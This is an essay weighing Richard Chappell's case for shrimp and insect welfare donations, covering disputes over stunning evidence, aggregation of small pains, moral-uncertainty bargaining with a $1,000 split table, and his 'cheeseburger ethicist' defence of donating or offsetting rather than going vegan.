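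Blary and colleagues consider the benefit of stunning ambiguous. After a shock alone, the shrimp lay still, but their brain activity returned to normal within 20 seconds. The shock may hurt them, and the ice may then hurt them too. No one knows whether the 10 percent level marks a loss of consciousness. Wojtas replies that critics compare stunning with an ideal slurry that farms rarely achieve, especially in the tropics, and that they should compare it with what farms actually do. He is right about the comparison, but he works for the charity and says it can't publish much of its field evidence.

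Both sides also argue about tail flips. The charity's summary, *University of Stirling Study (2026)*, reports that stunned shrimp flipped once and then lay still, while shrimp in ice alone kept flipping. But in an earlier experiment, shrimp abdomens separated from the brain moved when researchers put them in ice. The flipping may therefore be a reflex, and its absence doesn't prove that a shrimp feels nothing.

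### Can anyone trust numbers like these?

The reader titotal also complained that many quantified analyses are just gut feelings with a number attached, though titotal hadn't looked closely at shrimp. Another reader, Michael Dickens, answered that attaching a number at least makes a gut feeling easier to criticise. The calculation above supports his point, since the 20-minute figure seemed reliable until someone measured it. Chappell accepts discounts for weak evidence, and replied that he was objecting to the claim that different values can't be compared even in principle. A tenfold discount would cut the 15.5 hours to about 1.5, and a donor could still compare that with the alternatives.

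JWS thought Chappell had misdescribed his opponents, many of whom avoid precise numbers because they think earlier attempts to quantify the good led people to do terrible things. JWS added that people reasoned about ethics long before anyone calculated cost-effectiveness, and saw no need to accept a method under which a 1 percent chance can settle everything. Chappell agreed that over-quantifying can be dangerous in practice and referred JWS to *Good Judgment with Numbers*. That reply answers the worry about terrible acts but makes his title too strong. Someone who avoids numbers because they have seen people misuse them is thinking about trade-offs, even if they end up neglecting shrimp.

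Anthony DiGiovanni made a more technical objection. Chappell seems to offer a choice between estimating openly and estimating by gut feeling. As a third option, DiGiovanni proposes suspending judgment about an action's total effect on the world and deciding on other grounds, such as what other plausible moral views recommend. Dickens suspected that someone could prove that every set of decisions contains hidden estimates, along the lines of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under that theorem, anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of something. But the theorem doesn't cover someone who suspends judgment, because one of its conditions is that the person can rank any two options.

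Chappell suggests a possible answer in a later post. If you give some credence to being clueless about the future and some to the view that ordinary good things tend to turn out well, only the second gives you a reason to act, so it should decide what you do. This works if each possibility has a definite value, but not if you can say only that a gift's total effect lies between −1,000 and +1,000 hours. Adding 15 hours shifts the range to between −985 and +1,015, so you still can't say whether the gift is good. However, DiGiovanni agrees that people shouldn't dismiss shrimp welfare and doesn't think we are clueless about it. His objection matters more for someone trying to count every distant effect of a donation.

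### Do many small pains add up?

These calculations all add one shrimp's suffering to another's. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that suffering doesn't add up across individuals, because nobody experiences the total. If he is right, the larger number alone doesn't make sparing 1,500 shrimp better than sparing one. The same would be true of saving 1,500 children, which means few donors to human charities can consistently use this argument against shrimp.

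A more moderate view is that similar pains add up but trivial ones never amount to agony. On this view, no number of mild headaches is as bad as one person's torture, and perhaps no number of shrimp deaths is as bad as one person suffocating. Adelstein rejects this view, and he also thinks that 20 minutes of suffocation counts as serious even at 3 percent of human intensity. That is doubtful, since 3 percent of agony might feel like mild discomfort.

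His best reply is that nobody can be sure the pain is mild. Rethink Priorities' figures imply about a 5 percent chance that shrimp can feel pain more intensely than humans can. If their deaths are close to the worst pain they can feel, then a 5 percent chance of 500 hours of agony counts as much as 25 certain hours, and this calculation doesn't depend on adding up mild pains. To dismiss it, someone would have to be nearly certain that shrimp pain is mild, or refuse to act on small chances of serious harm.

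### Insects and other uncertain cases

Chappell lists insect sentience, with AI safety, among the speculative questions that nobody can avoid when choosing where to give. Even a donor who ignores insects is taking a position on it. Chappell doesn't suggest a credence or a moral weight for insects, and there is no insect figure comparable to his 500 hours of shrimp suffering averted per dollar. Using Rethink Priorities' median estimates, a charity for black soldier flies would have to avert about 1,200 hours of suffering per dollar to match the shrimp charity.

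The evidence is better for some insects than for whiteleg shrimp. Birch and his colleagues later found strong evidence that adult flies and mosquitoes meet six of the eight criteria, compared with one for whitelegs. But farmers mostly kill black soldier flies as larvae, and Fischer had adult insects in mind when he chose which species to study. It is also unclear how bad an insect's pain could be. Entomologists have described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, which suggests a low *w*, but such reports are anecdotes and nobody knows how typical they are.

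Chappell asks people to reflect carefully before settling on an extreme credence, especially when experts who have looked into the question disagree with them. He doesn't ask them to take every possible moral patient seriously. He accepts that some claims deserve a credence near zero, and says that a middling credence isn't automatically more reasonable than an extreme one. Someone who puts *p* × *w* near zero for flies meets his standard if they have studied the evidence, but not if they have never thought about flies.

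## How much of one person's money and effort should go to animals?

Even a donor who decides that shrimp charities do the most good per dollar will probably spend most of their money on themselves and their family. Chappell considers it wishful thinking to conclude that utilitarianism must be wrong to ask for more. He thinks we are all deeply imperfect, and that's OK. Since moral motivation is limited, the useful question is where our effort does the most good. He thinks most educated people in rich countries could do whatever they like with 90 percent of their income and still save dozens of lives with the rest.

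In a post for the 2025 shrimp fundraiser, which he jokingly presented as a campaign for shrimp centrists, Chappell models a person as a group of imagined subagents. Each represents one outlook and has a share of the person's resources to spend. Most of the money stays with subagents who care about friends, family and personal projects. The charitable part goes to others, who might represent the global poor, animals and the far future.

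Chappell grants that there is a strong case that shrimp welfare far outweighs the welfare of people now alive, so a donor who followed the calculation would give shrimp the whole charitable budget. He instead advises giving the subagent that represents shrimp a share proportionate to one's confidence in the shrimp-friendly outlook, which "surely shouldn't be zero". He compares this to a liberal democracy, where no single party controls everything. He thinks most people have the opposite problem, because none of their subagents represents animals.

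### Worldview diversification and bargaining

Worldview diversification means dividing resources among several moral outlooks instead of giving everything to the one that scores highest. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted it for giving away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. A donor who does this estimates how strong the reasons for each option are under each moral theory, weights the estimates by their credence in the theories, and picks the option with the highest total. In *The train to crazy town* (2026), Chappell suggests that maximising in this way may suit ideal agents but is too risky for the rest of us.

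His model draws partly on the philosopher Harry Lloyd's bargaining approach to moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from the intuition that someone with *x* percent credence in a moral theory should use *x* percent of their resources as that theory recommends. They treat each theory as an economic agent that owns its share and can make deals with the others. Lloyd calls his own version the property rights theory.

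The deals matter because proportional shares alone can be wasteful. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that wants more happy people to exist and one that thinks creating anyone is gravely wrong. If each theory spends half her savings, one half funds a fertility charity, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both theories would rather she gave everything to malaria nets. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions she gives to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues use these illustrative values:

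- First theory: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Second theory: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, while giving everything to malaria is worth 3 on both. The paper uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the option that maximises the product of the two theories' gains over what happens without a deal. That product is highest, at 3 × 3 = 9, when all the money goes to malaria.

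This method also prevents a theory from determining the choice just because its stakes are enormous. If all the second theory's values were multiplied by ten, the product would be ten times larger for every option, so the best option would stay the same. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* concludes that, in practice, bargaining supports something like worldview diversification, while maximising expected choiceworthiness pushes donors towards fanatical longtermism.

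When a donor is choosing between shrimp and people, the subagents will often have no deal to make, so the shares stay proportional. The meat-eater problem may be an exception. If one human charity increases meat consumption more than another, the shrimp's subagent might give the human subagent some of its money to choose the charity that increases it less.

### How would someone split $1,000?

Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give. The shrimp-friendly outlook gives shrimp suffering a moral weight of 0.2, so Chappell's figure of 500 hours of suffering averted per dollar is equivalent to 100 human hours. On the rival outlook, a gift to shrimp achieves nothing. A human charity averts 10 hours of suffering per dollar on either outlook. The last row of the table uses his ten-year figure of 5,000 hours. All these inputs are illustrative.

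| Credence in the shrimp outlook | Hours per dollar if it is right | Proportional split (shrimp / human) | Expected hours from the split | Expected hours from giving all to the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | $50 / $950 | 9,750 | 10,000 (human) |
| 10% | 100 | $100 / $900 | 10,000 | 10,000 (either) |
| 30% | 100 | $300 / $700 | 16,000 | 30,000 (shrimp) |
| 30% | 1,000 | $300 / $700 | 97,000 | 300,000 (shrimp) |

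According to the calculation, a sceptic who gives $50 to shrimp loses very little. A donor with 30 percent credence who splits the money loses almost half of the expected benefit, or more than two thirds if the stunners last. In return, the split guarantees at least 7,000 hours, whereas giving everything to shrimp has a 70 percent chance of achieving nothing.

Shrimp get $300 in both of the last two rows, although the stakes are ten times higher in the last one. Proportional shares prevent swamping because they don't grow with the stakes. The shrimp's subagent can therefore use the number of hours averted per dollar to choose a charity, but that number doesn't affect how much it gets to spend. Chappell considered making the shares depend partly on the stakes, but he isn't sure anyone could do this without bringing swamping back. He admits that the allocation is somewhat arbitrary and considers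 this a real drawback.

The shares also depend on how a donor divides the outlooks. When a reader asked how many subagents one busy person could manage, Chappell suggested three broad groups: reducing suffering, reliably increasing what people are able to do, and long shots with very high potential impact. He would add a fourth only if a deeper principle were at stake. With equal shares, the first group would have $333, and shrimp might get all of it. If the donor gave human and animal suffering separate subagents, the animals' share would fall to $250, even though the donor had learned nothing new about shrimp.

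Chappell had proposed these groups earlier, in a post on Open Philanthropy's worldviews. He thought charities for the global poor needed a better defence than a preference for humans, and argued that their work has lasting effects because a healthy child grows up to contribute to the world. Rohin Shah objected that a donor who wanted such effects would probably stop targeting people in extreme poverty and spend more on education. Chappell replied that helping people in poor countries is so much cheaper that it is probably still the better choice. But this defence makes the share for humans depend on distant effects that are hard to measure, and people often complain that the effects of shrimp charities are hard to measure too.

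### Does splitting fit with his expected-value reasoning?

When Chappell gave $1,000 to the Shrimp Welfare Project in 2024, he said he found it "psychologically comforting" to diversify. He acknowledged that concentrating one's giving may technically have greater expected value, but said that diversifying makes it easier to back long shots. By 2025 he was also citing uncertainty, writing that a theory on which people should put everything into one cause might be true, but that nobody is likely to be in a position to be absolutely confident in it.

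Uncertainty alone doesn't justify splitting a donation, because expected value already takes it into account. *Philanthropic diversification*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the standard argument. If a donor's first dollar does the most good at one charity, the second dollar should go there too, and so on until the money runs out. The argument fails once a charity has used up its best opportunities, but $1,000 is too little to do that at a charity with revenue of $2.9 million. One of Chappell's readers argued that diminishing returns would lead even a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness to diversify. Another, Simon, replied that almost all effective altruist donors give too little for returns to fall noticeably.

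Chappell's position is also awkward because he criticised certainty bias in 2024. The donor with 30 percent credence seems to show the same bias, giving up an expected 14,000 hours for a guaranteed 7,000.

His original defence still works for some people. If diversifying makes a donor comfortable enough to give $1,875 instead of $1,000, the split donation does as much expected good as giving $1,000 to one charity would have done. The defence doesn't apply to someone who would happily give the same amount to one charity.

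In 2026 he added that people are bad at calculating expected value and that intuitions often contain information that is hard to model. This is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 100 hours per dollar. But a donor who distrusts it can lower it, as GiveWell does with weakly supported estimates, and then give everything to whichever charity has the highest estimate. Chappell could reply that people often can't find the flaw in an argument, so they don't know how far to lower the estimate, and a fixed share limits the damage. That is sensible protection against a very persuasive argument for a bad cause, though this donor could waste at most $1,000.

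The bargaining theory doesn't entirely solve the problem either, because it deals with uncertainty about morality. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that this differs from uncertainty about facts, partly because moral theories may have no common scale for comparing their values. Whether shrimp feel pain is mostly a question of fact. A utilitarian subagent that thought there was a 30 percent chance that they do would calculate the expected value and might give its whole share to shrimp. Chappell lets subagents represent disagreements about which beings are sentient, but he needs a further reason to do so.

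The case for diversifying is much stronger for society as a whole, since returns would certainly fall if everyone's charitable money went to shrimp. But society now spends almost nothing on them. Chappell accordingly says that someone willing to commit entirely to a neglected cause, such as shrimp welfare, might be doing the most to balance society's portfolio.

### Can anyone be moderate about insects?

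Adelstein thinks a moderate position on insects is impossible. He begins with C. S. Lewis's remark that Christianity is of no importance if false and of infinite importance if true, but can't be moderately important. Adelstein says that nearly 600 billion insects die every second. Even if each death were only one six-millionth as bad as a human experience as painful as dying, he thinks the total would still be the worst thing in the world. His figures imply the equivalent of 100,000 such experiences a second, although he gives the total as 50,000.

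He thinks this holds whether insects' lives are good or bad. If they are mostly bad, reducing insect populations should be a top priority. If they are mostly good, human civilisation has been a disaster, because it has prevented quadrillions of insects from existing. A person could give each insect a moral weight so tiny that insects together mattered only moderately, but Adelstein considers that arbitrary, because how bad it is for one insect to die can't depend on how many others there are.

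One reader replied that a person could give some credence to views that make insects hugely important and some to views that make them unimportant, and conclude that they are moderately important. Another pointed out that averaging these views still makes insects hugely important. If there is a 50 percent chance that total insect suffering matters 10,000 times as much as total human suffering, and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all, it matters 5,000 times as much in expectation.

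A third reader noticed a problem with such calculations. Suppose insects are equally likely to matter 10,000 times as much as humans or 0.0001 times as much. On average, insects then matter about 5,000 times as much as humans when measured in human units, but humans matter about 5,000 times as much as insects when measured in insect units. These results contradict each other, so a donor has to decide how much is at stake under each possibility before averaging. Once they do, the argument for insects usually still holds. For example, a 50 percent chance of preventing ten million human deaths is still far better than saving 1,000 people for certain.

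Subagents offer a better answer because they let Chappell agree with Adelstein that no plausible outlook makes insects moderately important, and still say that a person who is unsure which outlook is right should give insects a moderate share of their money. In 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar dilemma about all animals and decided to stop following the reasoning for the sake of his sanity. Chappell thinks that was a pretty good response and offers subagents as a principled reason for it.

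Insects are harder to fit into this scheme than shrimp. People who care about insects may disagree about whether there should be more or fewer of them. If a donor has a subagent for each view, the two may fund work that cancels out, like Jane's fertility and contraception charities. They would do better to agree to fund something both want, such as a less painful way to kill farmed insects.

The human subagent's spending affects insects too. Adelstein estimates that each dollar given to charities that save human lives prevents about 14,000 years of insect life. By that estimate, a donor who gives $900 to such a charity and $100 to help insects prevents 12.6 million insect-years with the first gift, which may matter far more to insects than anything the second can do. Driving to the shop also kills insects, and setting aside part of a charity budget for them doesn't settle whether to drive.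 Dividing a donor into subagents therefore limits how much of the donor's money goes to insects, but it doesn't show that the rest of what the donor does is acceptable from the insects' point of view.

### The cheeseburger ethicist

Chappell's own diet raises a similar question about effort. He has confessed to being what Schwitzgebel calls a "cheeseburger ethicist", a moral philosopher who agrees that eating meat is wrong but does it anyway. People often assume that a utilitarian must be vegan, and he finds it a little embarrassing to correct them.

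Chappell says that farmed animals' interests plainly outweigh our interest in eating them, so buying a cheeseburger is a moral mistake. But he thinks it would be a greater mistake to spend effort correcting it if the same effort could do far more good elsewhere, for instance through donations. He compares buying meat to staying up too late playing computer games, which he knows is irrational but doesn't think is worth a great struggle to stop.

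Chappell suggests starting with the dietary changes that matter most, such as eating less chicken and turkey and buying pasture-raised eggs. Going from a 90 percent ethical diet to a 100 percent one may do less good for the effort. If he could persuade ten people either to become vegan or to donate to effective animal charities, he would choose the donations.

In the same confession, he said he had given over $10,000 to animal causes and planned to give more. He opened his 2025 shrimp fundraiser with $2,000, half of what he had earned from paid subscriptions that year. To balance it, he promised GiveDirectly all his subscription revenue from that December.

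One reader said that buying meat is a lot like paying puppy torturers for a video of their work. Chappell answered that the difference is psychological. He considers both acts very unjustified, but thinks only paying the torturers warrants especially serious guilt, just as walking past a drowning child seems worse than failing to donate. The reader then imagined someone who keeps a piglet in a dark cage for six months before killing it, and asked why paying somebody else to do this should remove the guilt. This is a strong reply. Distance may excuse a shopper who has never thought about farms, but it is a weaker excuse for a philosopher who has described them in detail.

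Another reader thought that even one factory-farmed chicken matters a lot, and that giving up chicken would be among the better things a person could do for the effort. Chappell seems to partly agree, since he advises cutting back on chicken first.

### Does going vegan compete with donating?

Chappell's argument depends on the idea that diet and donations draw on the same limited supply of effort. Asked what was so hard about going vegan, he mentioned changing old habits and missing particular tastes. He said going vegan was reasonable to ask of people, but that he would much rather donate more. His questioner replied that most of the effort comes at the start and that people adapt. Another reader didn't think of moral efforts as interchangeable, and pointed out that people who donate to animal charities are more likely to be vegan. Chappell answered that this correlation doesn't rule out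 trade-offs, because what matters is how much more a person could give.

Chappell is right about the correlation, but he hasn't shown that becoming vegan would make him give less. The best evidence for a trade-off is his remark that he sometimes donates extra specifically to offset his diet, and wouldn't otherwise feel motivated to. Offsetting means donating to prevent at least as much harm as one's own consumption causes. He denies that this makes the harm permissible. Still, offsetting is more than most people do, and he notes that people asked to abstain or offset usually refuse.

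FarmKind advertised offsets in January 2026. It estimates that donating $276 a year does as much for animals as going vegan, so $10,000 would cover about 36 years. A vegan advocate who works on animal welfare policy replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that an offset is only a "motivating fiction". They argued that someone who gives $20,000 a year should also be vegan, and that giving another $276 doesn't change this, because the extra money was always worth giving. This is a good objection to treating a donation as permission not to be vegan. Chappell doesn't treat donations that way, and the idea of offsetting seems to get him to donate.

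The advocate accepts that a person should keep eating meat if going vegan would cost them more than $276 a year in lost productivity, provided they donated the difference. The dispute is then mostly about costs. The advocate says a vegan diet would save the average American about $2,796 a year, ten times FarmKind's price, but also puts the saving at 21 to 34 percent of food costs. Those figures imply an annual food bill of at least $8,200, which looks more like a household's than one person's. Donating even a third of the $2,796 would make going vegan the better choice for anyone who finds it easy.

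Vegans may also influence other people. The advocate estimated that each vegan leads five to ten others to become or stay vegan over a lifetime. A reader replied that about 82 percent of vegetarians and vegans eventually lapse, which would leave roughly one lasting convert out of five. Chappell answered an earlier version of the argument about influence by saying that donations are also visible and can lead others to give. That is true for a blogger who announces his donations, but most people's friends see what they eat far more often than what they give.

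The cost of offsetting is also a doubtful guide to what to eat. Chappell (2022), in *Meat Externalities*, discussed Alexander's argument that people should eat beef instead of chicken because beef is cheaper to offset. Alexander estimated that offsetting the climate damage from eating beef would cost $22 a year, while offsetting the suffering caused by eating chicken would cost $360, though the second figure was very tentative. Chappell called the comparison interesting but "questionably relevant". A terrible harm can cost little to prevent, and someone who never pays for the offset still causes all of the harm.

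Chappell preferred to compare the harms, using work by the economist Kevin Kuruc. Under Kuruc's baseline assumptions, the meat in one American's diet causes about $100,000 worth of animal suffering a year and only $47 worth of climate damage. Chappell assumed that the diet was half beef and half chicken, which halves Alexander's offset prices. Spending $11 would then prevent $47 of climate damage, or about $4 per dollar spent, while spending $180 would prevent $100,000 of suffering, or about $556 per dollar. He warned that the figures were unreliable, and they depend on farmed animals having lives that are bad overall. If that is right, he thought meat eaters should eat no meat but beef and prioritize offsetting animal suffering over offsetting carbon.
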